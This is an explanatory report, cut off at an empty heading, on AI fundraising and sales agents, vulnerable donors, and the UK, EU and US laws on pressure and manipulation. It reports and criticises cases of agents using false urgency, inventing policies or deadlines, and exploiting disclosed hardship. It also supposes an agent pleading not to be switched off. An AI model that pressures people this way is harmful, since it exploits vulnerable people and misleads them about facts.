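# How an AI fundraising or sales agent should treat a hesitant or vulnerable person

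## The agent, its operator and the person it asks for money

A soliciting agent is an AI system that talks to people to get a donation or a sale. Charities, universities and companies run these agents in website chat windows, by text message and email, and by phone. Most people who meet one are in no difficulty, and they buy, give or leave. Others hesitate or refuse, and a few are ill, grieving, confused or short of money when the agent asks. Fundraisers and salespeople have long faced the question of how to treat these people, and most of the existing answers date from when humans did the asking.

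### Where these agents already work

The most closely measured deployment is commercial. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 websites, including furniture shops, hotels and language schools, from May to September 2026. The chat window opened with a line identifying the agent as an AI. Javo then asked what the visitor needed, recommended something, answered objections and proposed a next step, such as adding an item to the basket. Tannenbaum randomly assigned visitors to Javo, a general-purpose AI model, no agent or, on 20 sites, the site's own staff. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent. On the staffed sites, 11.26% of people who started a chat with Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who started one with a human. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo and found many of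 the sites through existing clients, so a typical shop might see a smaller gain.

In September 2026 Trussell, a British anti-poverty charity, received what it calls the country's first donation made entirely through an AI agent (Civil Society, *UK's first donation made entirely through AI agent received by Trussell*, 2026). The donor chatted with an agent on the website of GoCardless, a bank payments company, and the agent explained Trussell's work and how the charity uses its money. The donor then picked a monthly amount, entered bank details and authorised a Direct Debit, which lets a charity collect money from a bank account until the donor cancels. *First AI agent donation made to a UK charity* (Lake, 2026) gives the options as £5, £10 or £15, all of them monthly, so none suited a donor who meant to give £5 once.

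*monday.com's Harmony voice AI lifted car broker's deals 9%, client says* (Rijo, 2026) describes a voice agent that makes sales calls in four markets and passes interested people to human salespeople.

Most of the long correspondences between AI agents and donors are in the United States. Givzey, a Boston company, supplies universities and charities with what it calls virtual engagement officers, which have a first name and a computer-generated face. They contact donors for months by text, email and video, and can post a note in robotic handwriting. Cleveland State University launched one, Ava, in May 2025. Karabin (2026), in *Cleveland State University utilizing AI to boost alumni/donor involvement*, reports that Ava has 1,085 people on its list, compared with 125 to 150 for a human fundraiser, and that the share of them who give has risen from 11% to 20%. Karabin gives no comparison group,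 so some of that rise might have happened without Ava. Pulse 2.0's *Givzey* says the company has raised more than $20 million for 200 institutions, including The Salvation Army and UNICEF USA. People aged 50 to 70 responded most, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025), although Givzey had expected young alumni to.

### Who wants what

The developer, the company that trained the underlying model, also has a stake in each of these conversations. Developers earn money when other firms build on their models, and they now openly seek this kind of business. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Product to Hone AI Voice and Chat Agents* (2026) covers a product for customer support and outbound sales. A developer wants its models to be widely used and doesn't want to be associated with a scandal.

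The operator is the charity, company or agency that deploys the agent. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the person in the conversation does not see. A specialist vendor such as Givzey often acts as an intermediary between the developer and the operator. Operators want income now and goodwill later, but income is much easier to measure. Some operators set few limits on the agent. Susan Lewers, who oversees the agent Scarlet at the Illinois Institute of Technology, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, "I have not put a lot of limits on her", explaining that Scarlet can use only approved material.

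The person's interests are less clear-cut, because within a minute they may want to help, end the call, avoid looking mean and keep enough for the rent. Neither the developer nor the operator earns anything by working out which of those wishes matters most. A charity's beneficiaries also have real needs, which a fundraiser can always cite when pressing harder.

The agent has no financial stake of its own. Its conduct comes from its training and instructions, and Javo's training shows how an operator's interest shapes it. Tannenbaum's team took pairs of seller replies from similar points in real conversations and trained the model to prefer replies that came before a booking, a lead or a stated wish to buy over those that came before a stall or an exit. But people who stall are often just thinking, and people who leave are often refusing. This training would tend to count against a reply that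 honestly told a customer the sofa would not fit.

The same team also trained Javo on 34,000 examples of limits: it must not invent discounts or make claims absent from the catalogue, and it must provide a human on request. A version trained without those examples scored slightly higher on a sales test (7.13 out of 10 against 7.01) but much lower on a test of following store policy (58% against 73%). So those limits reduced its sales performance only slightly. Limits on how to treat a hesitant customer could reduce it more, because they apply when the sale is in doubt. Engineers have put a good deal of work into getting agents to handle that moment. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), seven evaluators blindly scored an agent's calls against human sellers' calls. The agent matched the humans at introductions and product information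 but did worse at handling objections and closing, so the team revised the prompt and the model until most of the gap had gone.

### Hesitation, refusal, vulnerability and capacity

Hesitation and refusal are easy to confuse. Hesitation is a response that neither accepts nor declines, such as a question, a doubt or a delay. People who refuse may be declining the ask (a single request for a gift or purchase), the conversation or all future contact, and they may do so in words or by hanging up or no longer replying. Hesitation and refusal are both things a person does, so the agent can observe them.

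The other two are facts about the person that may never become clear in the conversation. Someone is in vulnerable circumstances when their personal situation, lasting or temporary, makes them especially susceptible to harm. Mental capacity is a narrower concept, meaning the legal ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A person may have the capacity to give £10 but not to change their will, and someone who lacks capacity this evening may have it tomorrow. English law presumes that an adult has capacity and does not treat an unwise choice as proof that they lack it. Most people in vulnerable circumstances have capacity, and many people who hesitate or refuse are not vulnerable.

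In one invented case, a man reading a hospice's website calmly types "let me think". He is only hesitating, so the agent can answer a question or tell him how to come back. The agent would misread him if it treated his pause as an objection to overcome.

A woman whose husband died in that hospice last week opens the same chat and wants to give £200. She does not hesitate, and grief alone does not take away her capacity to decide. But she is in vulnerable circumstances, because tonight she might agree to give £50 a month, which she would turn down in the spring. Rejecting her gift would be unkind and probably insulting, so it is better for the agent to accept the £200 and not steer her toward a larger, regular or additional payment. Cases like hers will come up, because Givzey sells one version of its agent for approaching former hospital patients and another for gifts in wills.

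The problem most likely to go unnoticed is a person who agrees to everything. An elderly man on the telephone says yes to a monthly gift, yes to a bigger one, and yes again when the agent asks whether he would rather not give. In a log of outcomes, he would look like an ideal donor. The agent cannot tell whether he lacks capacity, has a bad line or speaks little English, but it does not need to know which. It does not have an informed decision from him, meaning a free choice made with an understanding of what is asked, by whom and at what cost, so it has no good basis for taking his money.

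A woman might tell a food bank's agent that she lives on benefits, once needed the food bank herself and would like to give £3 a month. She is vulnerable because a larger payment would hurt her more than it would hurt most donors, but she understands the gift. An agent that declines her £3, or advises her on budgeting, overrules a competent adult because she is poor. If the agent instead replies that she of all people knows what hunger is like and asks whether she could manage £10, it makes an exploitative push, because it uses the difficulty she disclosed as a reason to accept what the operator wants. Her case is awkward for any rule triggered by a word like "benefits", since another person might use the same word when starting to refuse.

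### Why a donation is not quite a sale

A customer who buys a sofa can find out whether the salesperson exaggerated and, if so, send it back. Tannenbaum's trial therefore counted returns and cancelled bookings to check whether Javo had pushed people into things they did not want (4.0% of orders came back, against 4.1% with no agent). Regretted donations are harder to detect because the donor receives nothing to inspect or send back. The benefit goes to a stranger, often far away, and the donor largely has to trust the charity to deliver it.

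Donors also have a weaker right to change their minds. A British shopper who buys online or by telephone usually has 14 days to cancel. A donor can stop future Direct Debit payments at any time but normally has no comparable right to recover a gift already made. Unlike most retail prices, the amount of a donation is also open to pressure, because a gift of £10 can always become £15.

Because giving depends so much on trust, an operator that is careless with it may lose more than one gift. *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026) surveyed 1,020 American donors in September 2026. About 32% said they would be less likely to give after a charity announced that it uses AI, and 11% said more likely, though people do not always act as they say they will in surveys. Seven in ten were concerned about AI bots portrayed as humans representing a charity. Wheaton College is piloting a Givzey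 agent named Sarah, and one graduate told The Wheaton Wire (*Human & Chatbot*) that the implicit message was that the college wants alumni's money without wanting to engage with them.

### Olive Cooke and the reforms after 2015

The case of one donor, Olive Cooke, strongly influenced Britain's present fundraising rules. Cooke, a 92-year-old from Bristol who had sold Remembrance poppies for the Royal British Legion for decades, took her own life in May 2015. UK Fundraising's *FRSB publishes interim report into fundraising practices following Olive Cooke allegations* recounts that two national newspapers linked her death to charity mailings and telephone calls before the coroner had reported. Her family rejected the link, and TFN's *Olive Cooke was overwhelmed by charities demanding cash* notes that she had lived with depression for several years. The evidence does not show that charities caused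 her death. Her family did say that the number of appeals upset her, and investigators examined that narrower complaint.

The Prime Minister, David Cameron, asked the Fundraising Standards Board, then the self-regulatory body for charity fundraising, to investigate the case of Olive Cooke. The board questioned charities across the country, and 1,442 of its members replied. Its report, *FRSB Investigation into Charity Fundraising Practices instigated by Mrs Olive Cooke’s case* (2016), found that 99 charities held her details and that she had given to 88 of them. Their mailings to her rose from 119 in 2000 to 466 in 2014. The 2014 figure was probably only about a sixth of the total, because she had told the *Bristol Post* that she once received 267 charity mailings in a month.

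Hardly any of the charities had behaved outrageously. On average, each sent her just under six mailings a year, some of them newsletters. She received so much mail because charities bought and swapped lists with her name on them. Of the 99 charities, 70 had obtained her name from a third party in this way. Of the 24 that had passed it on, 21 claimed she had consented, but in nearly every case this meant only that she had not objected. Just 14 charities put an opt-out box in every mailing, 56 left it to her to contact them, and 16 gave her no way to opt out. Only five had any record of her asking them to stop.

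Givzey cites an opt-out rate of 0.1% among the donors its agents write to. The rate may well reflect contented donors, but it doesn't prove that they are content. Olive Cooke had never asked 94 charities to stop contacting her, and her family described her as distressed and overwhelmed.

The news of her death brought the Board 384 complaints in three weeks, over a third of them about approaches to elderly or vulnerable people. The Institute of Fundraising, which then wrote the sector's code, changed it:

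- Every addressed appeal had to carry a clear and simple way to opt out.
- Telephone fundraisers had to end a call when asked, and agencies had to call from a number that people could identify.
- Charities could no longer sell supporters' data, and a further change would require express permission before sharing it.
- The code lost the phrase "reasonable persuasion", which had licensed some pressing, and gained a ban on unreasonably intrusive behaviour that puts undue pressure on a person to donate.

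Undue pressure here means influence that gets a payment by making refusal harder and not by giving reasons to pay.

In July 2015, an undercover *Daily Mail* report accused callers at GoGen, a telephone fundraising agency, of hounding elderly and vulnerable people. The Fundraising Standards Board later ruled that GoGen and four of its clients, the British Red Cross, Macmillan Cancer Support, the NSPCC and Oxfam, had breached telephone fundraising standards, even though the charities had not made the calls themselves (UK Fundraising, *FRSB rules that GoGen and four national charities breached telephone fundraising standards*, 2016). Oxfam's chair, Karen Brown, told a parliamentary inquiry that "our monitoring procedures were not adequate to the task", The Independent reported. A charity that uses an AI agent to ask for money is in much the same position. In *New guidance to support charities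 using AI in fundraising*, James, a board member of the Fundraising Regulator, which replaced the Board in 2016, says that trustees are ultimately accountable for how their charity uses AI to raise money.

### When a machine does the asking

AI makes fundraising conversations much cheaper. In Tannenbaum's trial, a chat with Javo cost $0.06 and a chat with a member of staff cost $3.40. When staff do the calling, a charity has to choose whom to call, and that limit protected people although nobody designed it to. Writing in The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025), Allison Fine worries that AI will enlarge a "hamster wheel" of endless solicitation. Olive Cooke's case suggests that this could cause harm even if every operator behaves well. One woman might be an alumna of a university, a former patient of a hospital and a supporter of an animal charity, each with its own courteous agent and its own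 suppression list, the record of people it must not contact again. None of the three would see how many requests she received in total. Britain's Fundraising Preference Service, which grew out of the 2015 reforms, lets a person block charities by name, but somebody has to know about it and use it.

An agent also does not tire or feel embarrassed. It can take its thousandth refusal of the day as politely as its first, and no bonus depends on its next call. But a human caller who hears a frail or tearful voice may falter and abandon the script out of discomfort, and an agent has no such restraint unless somebody builds one in. Even so, discomfort evidently did not restrain all of the human callers at GoGen.

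AI agents make much better records possible. The Board had to use questionnaires to reconstruct what mail Olive Cooke had received, and 17 charities could not say where they had got her name. An operator can keep every word its agent exchanges and search the conversations for people who said they were confused or asked to stop. These records will also contain what people disclosed about their illnesses and debts, so the operator needs to protect them.

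Finally, a fault in an agent reaches everyone it talks to, while a rude fundraiser spoils a few dozen calls. Lewers had what she called a moment of panic when Scarlet texted a year-end video to its whole list before she had seen it, though the video turned out to be fine. Javo held about 452,000 conversations on a single frozen version of its model. Auditors found prohibited pressure tactics, such as false urgency, in 0.01% of the turns they checked. With a median of eight messages per conversation, about half of them from the agent, that rate would mean about 180 such messages over five months. The rate doesn't show what circumstances the recipients were in that day.

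## Which laws and codes apply, and who answers for the agent

The rules that govern a conversation usually depend on where the person is, whether they get anything for their money, and who runs the agent. A shop that sells a sofa to someone in Leeds must comply with consumer law, while a charity that asks the same person for £10 answers mainly to a voluntary code. If the person lives in Lyon, the EU's AI Act covers both the sale and the charity's request, and if they live in Chicago, the US Constitution protects much of what the charity wants to say. The operator's location matters less, because British regulators can act against foreign companies that target British consumers, and the EU's rules apply to AI systems whose output people use in the EU. Telephone, consent and disclosure laws add further duties, which the next section covers.

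### The British fundraising code

The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers charitable fundraising throughout the UK, including by organisations not registered with the Regulator. It has far fewer rules than the 2019 code it replaced, and many state a principle followed by a few examples. Under one rule, fundraisers must take all reasonable steps to act in a way that reflects well on fundraising, which includes not putting undue pressure on people and letting them end a conversation.

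The Regulator argues that fundraisers can apply principles like these to new methods without waiting for specific advice. That is useful for AI agents, which a 2019 rulebook would mostly not have covered. But words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate" are too vague for an engineer to program directly, so each operator has to decide what these words mean in its own chats. The operator should write down its reasons, because the Regulator may ask for them after a complaint.

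The code is not legally binding, but a charity that breaks the law while fundraising automatically breaches it. The Regulator can investigate, usually publishes any breach it finds, and can ask a registered charity to take the Fundraising Badge off its materials, but it cannot fine anyone. These penalties are mild, although bad publicity can do a charity considerable harm. A separate panel handles complaints about Scottish charities operating in Scotland.

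### Contracts with outside fundraisers

Charities in England and Wales that pay someone else to ask for money have a firmer legal duty. Under section 59 of the *Charities Act 1992*, a professional fundraiser may ask for money only under a written agreement with the charity. Since November 2016, as part of the reforms that followed Olive Cooke's death, that agreement has had to specify:

- any voluntary fundraising standards the fundraiser agrees to follow;
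- how the fundraiser will protect vulnerable people and the wider public from unreasonable intrusion, unreasonably persistent approaches and undue pressure;
- how the charity can monitor compliance.

If the agreement leaves any of this out, the fundraiser cannot enforce it against the charity or collect its fee unless a court allows it. A charity can also ask a court to stop someone fundraising for it without a proper agreement. This section gives donors no right to sue, so it protects them only if the charity insists on good terms and checks that the fundraiser follows them.

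It is unclear whether section 59 covers a company that supplies an AI agent. The *Charities Act 1992* defines a professional fundraiser as a business mainly engaged in raising money for good causes, or anyone else who solicits for a charity for more than a small reward (£10 a day or £1,000 a year). Soliciting can take any form. The agent is not a person, so it cannot be a professional fundraiser, but its supplier might be. A vendor that chooses which donors to approach, runs the conversations and takes a fee closely resembles a telephone fundraising agency, while one that licenses software for the charity's staff to set up and run is more like an equipment supplier. A payments company may also come close to meeting the definition, because a firm that has an arrangement with a charity to receive gifts on its behalf can count as soliciting them.

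Many AI vendors probably fall somewhere in between. The easy solution is to put the section 59 terms in every such contract. Vendors have reason to agree, because they are the ones who could lose their fees. The code also supports this. It requires a charity to have a written agreement with any outside fundraiser other than a volunteer, to be able to end that agreement to protect its reputation, and to make all reasonable efforts to monitor the work.

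### What the Regulator expects of charities that use AI

On 8 December 2025 the Fundraising Regulator announced separate guidance on AI, *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*. It holds a charity accountable for anything that AI wholly or partly generates for its fundraising, including when an outside fundraiser uses the tool. The charity should assess the risks before using any AI tool, and the Regulator recommends running a small pilot and reporting the results to the trustees. More than one or two trustees should understand the technology.

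The Regulator also wants a human to check AI-generated content before a charity uses it. Because nobody can check each reply in a live conversation, it asks charities to monitor and audit chatbots and telephone voicebots instead. *Mechanical minds in charity fundraising* (Dalley, Brock and James, 2026), a law firm's reading of the guidance, recommends a "human-in-the-loop", who could either monitor the tool's performance or approve material before release. Approval works for a fundraising email, but monitoring is the only realistic option for an agent holding a thousand conversations.

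Dalley and colleagues also warn that the hidden logic of AI systems makes it difficult to create an audit trail. That seems too pessimistic for a soliciting agent. The Regulator would mostly need to know whether the agent pressed a widow for more money, and a transcript will show that even though it won't show why.

In September 2026 Winyard, the Regulator's director of policy, "strongly encouraged" firms that advise charities on AI to reflect the Regulator's guidance in what they publish (*Support and advice for fundraisers should reflect our AI guidance*). UK Fundraising somewhat overstated this in *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too*, taking it to mean that AI vendors are now expected to build the Regulator's position into what they sell. Winyard was writing about advice and information, the Regulator may have no authority over these firms, and it has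 set out no way to make them comply. A charity that wants its vendor to follow the guidance should put that in the contract.

### The legal tests for a sale

British and EU consumer law have the same basic structure because the British rules grew out of the EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). EU countries apply the Directive through their own national laws. Britain now has the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. The Directive and the Act both ban certain practices outright. They also prohibit misleading and aggressive practices, but only if they are likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

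A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence is the most relevant of these for an agent that cannot shout or block a doorway. To establish it in Britain, an enforcer has to show that:

1. the seller had a position of power over the consumer;
2. the seller exploited that position to apply pressure;
3. the pressure significantly limited the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

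The enforcer then has to show the likely effect on the average consumer's decision. This is harder to prove than undue pressure under the fundraising code, which doesn't require a position of power. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, describes power broadly in its general guidance on the law, *Unfair commercial practices*. The guidance includes power that comes from the seller's expertise, the consumer's unfamiliarity with technology, or the consumer's vulnerable position. A seller could therefore have power over a customer even though the customer can close the chat window. In one of the guidance's examples, a funeral director's staff press a bereaved relative to buy a more expensive coffin to spare the family shame, and an AI agent selling headstones could easily use the same argument.

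The law normally judges a sales practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed and careful. If a seller could reasonably foresee that the practice would particularly affect a vulnerable group, the law looks instead at its likely effect on an average member of that group. British law lists age, health, credulity and circumstances as sources of vulnerability, and the CMA's examples of circumstances include mourning, divorce and losing a job. The EU wording is narrower. EU Monitor summarises it as covering age, naivety, and mental or physical infirmity, although the European Commission interpreted the list more broadly in guidance it adopted in December 2021.

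The seller need not have foreseen anything; it is enough that it could have. This is much easier to prove in a conversation. A shop that puts up a poster doesn't know who is grieving, but if a customer types that her husband has just died, the operator's system has a record of it.

The British list of outright bans has 32 entries. A sales agent could easily break several of them, including the bans on false time limits, persistent unwanted approaches, and telling a consumer that the seller's job depends on the sale. An AI has no livelihood to lose, but an agent that begged a customer to buy so that its owner would not switch it off would at least come close to breaking the last of these bans.

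The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says the same rules apply whether a customer deals with a person or an AI agent. A business should train and test its agent for compliance, have people check it regularly, and fix problems quickly, especially when the agent deals with vulnerable customers or large numbers of people. The penalty for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

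In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Federal law has no separate category for aggressive selling. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choice. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires intent. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, so an agent that holds hundreds of thousands of conversations could cause it even if each person loses only a modest sum.

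In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way to win refunds in court, so a first-time violator of section 5 may face little more than an order to stop.

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some uses of AI. The bans apply whether or not anything is sold, so they cover charities' fundraising agents as well as shops' sales agents. Two of the bans are relevant here.

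Article 5(1)(a) applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) applies, even without deception, when a system exploits a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

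Either ban covers a system that has the distorting effect, even if nobody intended it. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, which do not bind the courts, acknowledge that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from the rewards it receives in training. An agent whose training favours whatever was said before a sale could realistically pick them up this way.

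Most bad fundraising and selling will fall outside the ban because the harm it causes is below the threshold. Under the guidelines, harm can be financial or psychological as well as physical, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. One example in the guidelines is a system that targets older people with deceptive personalised offers likely to cost them a lot of money. A widow who is talked into paying £50 a month and cancels in the spring has a legitimate complaint, but probably not under Article 5. She probably would have a complaint under Article 5 if agents had talked her into handing over most of her savings.

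Her grief probably does not count under (b). The guidelines accept that temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt can count, but they exclude states that anyone might experience, such as loneliness. If bereavement is also excluded, only the ban on manipulation could help her. Operators should still take the Act seriously, since fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

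### When a gift falls outside consumer law

British rules on unfair practices apply when a trader promotes or supplies a product to a consumer, or obtains one from them. Charities can be traders, and *Unfair commercial practices* gives "asking for donations" as an activity that might make them traders. The product condition is harder to meet, because "product" covers goods, services, digital content, memberships and various rights, and someone who gives £10 and gets a thank-you message receives none of these.

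So on the most natural reading, a pure gift of money falls outside the rules. The CMA nevertheless mentions donations, perhaps because it was thinking of donated goods. It treats a request for unwanted clothes as covered because the clothes are a product that the consumer supplies. The CMA's guidance is not a definitive interpretation of the law, and a cautious charity would act as though the rules applied to its cash appeals too.

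There is less doubt when the donor gets something in return, because a museum membership with free entry or a ticket to a gala dinner is a product. An agent might begin by asking for a gift and end by selling a membership. It would be hard to apply two standards within one chat, so the simplest course is to apply the stricter one to the whole conversation.

The EU Directive also covers only products, so it has much the same gap. A donor in the EU can still rely on national fraud law and, in extreme cases, on Article 5. In England, lying to get a donation can be a crime under the Fraud Act 2006 if the liar is dishonest and intends to gain by it.

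In the United States, the FTC's authority under section 5 covers companies that operate for their own or their members' profit, which excludes most genuine charities but not the businesses they hire. In 2021 the FTC and dozens of state agencies took action against Associated Community Services, a telephone fundraising company, for making 1.3 billion deceptive calls that brought in more than $110 million. In many of the calls, an operator played recorded clips in response to what the donor said, an early, crude version of today's voice agents.

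### Why American states can't regulate appeals freely

American states have tried to control charity appeals more tightly, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly stopped them. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down two parts of a North Carolina law. One limited the fees of professional fundraisers, and the other required them to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what percentage of the money they had recently raised had gone to charities.

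Its main reason was that fundraisers usually describe a problem and argue for a cause when they ask for money, and the Court refused to treat the request separately from the argument. Charitable appeals therefore get full First Amendment protection, while ordinary advertising gets less. The Court also feared that requiring fundraisers to open with a statement about fees would make people hang up before they heard the case for giving. It pointed out that a state could publish the figures itself and prosecute fraud vigorously.

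In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed Illinois to pursue a fraud case against fundraisers who kept 85% of what they collected for a Vietnam veterans' charity. Illinois alleged that they told one donor that 90% or more went to the veterans. The Court held that charging a high fee or failing to mention it is not fraud in itself, but lying about it can be. The state would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the fundraisers knowingly made a false statement about something important, and that they meant to mislead donors and succeeded.

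That standard fits AI agents badly. An agent can invent a figure that nobody at the charity has seen, which makes it hard to identify anyone who knew the statement was false. A charity that reads its transcripts, notices the invention and leaves the agent running is more exposed to a fraud claim than one that never reads them. This discourages charities from checking, and state laws against misleading appeals can only partly correct the problem because the First Amendment limits them too.

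The two cases also limit what new laws could do. A statute that required a charity's agent to begin by disclosing its vendor's fee would conflict directly with *Riley*, and one that capped the number of asks in a conversation would probably be challenged too. American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI output. A state might argue that a machine has no right to free speech, but a charity that uses an agent to deliver its own appeal has a good argument that the speech is the charity's.

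### One false deadline

In an invented case, a woman is looking at a £900 sofa on a shop's website. She tells the sales agent that her employer has just cut her hours and she is worried about the cost. The agent replies that the sale price ends tonight, although it runs until the end of the month, and she buys the sofa.

In Britain this looks like a clear breach of the ban on false time limits. The agent made a false statement about how long particular terms would last, which pushed her to decide at once without time to think. Because the practice is on the banned list, an enforcer doesn't have to show that it would have changed the average consumer's decision, and her worry about money is irrelevant. The ban covers false statements made "in order to" force a quick decision, so the shop's best argument is that its agent had no purpose and simply got the date wrong. That might work if the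 agent also gave wrong dates that made offers seem longer, but few people would believe it if the errors always created urgency. Even if the argument succeeded, the false date could still be a misleading action, which doesn't require that purpose but does require a likely effect on the average consumer.

The case that this was an aggressive practice is weaker. The agent knew about her difficulty, but one false sentence may not amount to exploiting a position of power. The case would be stronger if the agent had told her that with her hours cut she couldn't afford to miss this price, because it would then have been using her difficulty to pressure her.

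The result is nearly the same under EU law. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the Directive as banning false claims about a "very limited time", and a deadline of tonight surely qualifies. Article 5 of the AI Act probably does not apply, because buying a £900 sofa early is unlikely to be significant harm. The harm might be significant if the agent had rushed her into a loan she could not repay. In the United States, the sentence would be deceptive under section 5 because it was false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and a deadline plainly matters to the choice.

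A charity's agent might instead tell a worried donor that a sponsor will double all gifts made before midnight, when the sponsor has set no deadline. Because she isn't buying anything, British consumer law probably doesn't apply. The fundraising code still forbids misleading donors, but the likely penalty is a published finding, not a fine. In the United States, the charity would probably be outside the FTC's jurisdiction, and a state alleging fraud would have to prove that somebody knew the claim was false. The law therefore protects the donor less than the sofa buyer against the same lie, even though she cannot take back her gift.

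The CMA considers a deadline unlikely to breach the ban if the offer really ends then and no similar offer follows shortly afterwards.

### When the agent departs from its instructions

The shop would still be responsible if its agent invented a deadline, even if the system prompt had told the agent never to do so. The CMA holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* also applies to a trader whether it acts personally or through someone acting on its behalf.

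The agent cannot be held liable, because it is not a legal person. Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but few are likely to disagree. Dalley and colleagues cite the episode as a warning about invented policies.

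Good instructions do help a British operator that faces criminal charges. Most of the unfair-practice offences are strict liability, so a prosecutor need not prove intent. An operator can defend itself by proving that the offence came from a mistake or another cause outside its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. A line in the system prompt would hardly be enough by itself. Test results, regular transcript reviews and a record of quick repairs would be much better evidence. An operator that already knew its agent sometimes made up deadlines would have trouble using this defence if the agent made up another. Directors can also be personally guilty if they consented to the offence or it resulted from their neglect.

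A vendor that runs a sales agent on a shop's behalf can also be liable. It can itself be a trader, and prosecutors can charge someone whose act or default caused another business to commit an offence. A vendor that trained its agent only to make sales and ignored complaints about false urgency would be an obvious candidate for prosecution. For donations, the charity stays accountable whatever its vendor did, as in the GoGen case, though it may recover its losses from the vendor if the contract allows.

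The developer of the underlying model is usually the hardest party to hold liable. It did not write the system prompt and may never see the conversation. But the AI Act's bans apply to companies that put a prohibited system on the market, so a developer that sold a model built to manipulate people would risk penalties. The EU's new product liability rules, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. However, they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not the purely financial loss of a person who regrets a payment.

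American regulators have recently moved away from pursuing companies that make AI tools. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, but it set that order aside in December 2025. In California, by contrast, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system has been barred since January 2026 from defending against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that the harm was not foreseeable.

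## Permission to make contact and what to disclose at the start

An operator needs permission to call, text or email someone first, but not to reply to a person who starts a conversation by opening a chat window on a charity's website. The operator has to confirm that it has permission before the agent starts work, because the agent cannot tell from a list of phone numbers how people got on the list.

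### Permission to call, text or email

In Britain, the main law is the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR), which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces. PECR covers direct marketing, and the ICO's *What are live direct marketing calls?* counts fundraising as marketing. A call about a practical matter, such as an expired bank card, is not marketing unless the caller also promotes something. An agent that calls about the card and then suggests a larger monthly gift has made a marketing call, so its operator needs to have cleared that number for marketing.

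In Britain, texts and emails normally require consent. Since 5 February 2026 charities have had an exception, the charitable purposes soft opt-in, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) traces to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under it, a charity can write to people who gave their contact details while supporting it or showing interest in its work, provided they could easily refuse at the time and can do so in every later message. The exception also covers direct messages on social media, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. An agent that texts donors for months, as Givzey's do in the United States, could therefore work in Britain without express consent, but it could not phone donors under the same exception.

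Consent for one channel doesn't extend to another. Someone who has agreed to live calls has not agreed to automated ones, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen.

Valid consent also does not show that the person was in a good state to give it. In *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2026), a man who described himself as a reformed problem gambler sued the company behind a betting brand he had used. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that the Court of Appeal held the test for consent to be purely objective. Roughly, a court looks at what the person did and how the company asked, not at whether a compulsion led the person to tick the box. An operator can therefore have lawful permission to contact someone whom it would be wrong to press for money.

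If a charity has no specific permission to contact someone, the Fundraising Regulator's code requires it to check the Fundraising Preference Service, the Mailing Preference Service and the Telephone Preference Service (TPS), a free register of people who do not want marketing calls. It must also exclude anyone who has told it to stop and anyone it knows has died. The operator should repeat these checks shortly before the agent dials, since a list checked in March will be out of date by June. In July 2026 the ICO (2026) fined two home improvement companies a total of £370,000. One of them had made 575,000 calls in six months to numbers on the TPS, and one person wrote, "I am a vulnerable pensioner… please stop."

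The code also bans fundraising calls after 9pm unless the person asked for a late call, calls to anyone who seems to be under 16, and calls to random numbers. In the United States, telemarketers, including companies that charities hire, may call only between 8am and 9pm in the recipient's time zone. Software can enforce all of these limits except the one on age, because the agent may not find out that it has called a child until the child answers.

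The code sets no maximum number of contacts, but a charity must be able to justify how often it contacts people, balancing its need to communicate against "bombarding people". The low cost of an agent's calls doesn't justify making more of them, so the charity should write down a reason for each planned contact and count texts, emails, calls and video messages together.

### How telephone law treats a synthetic voice

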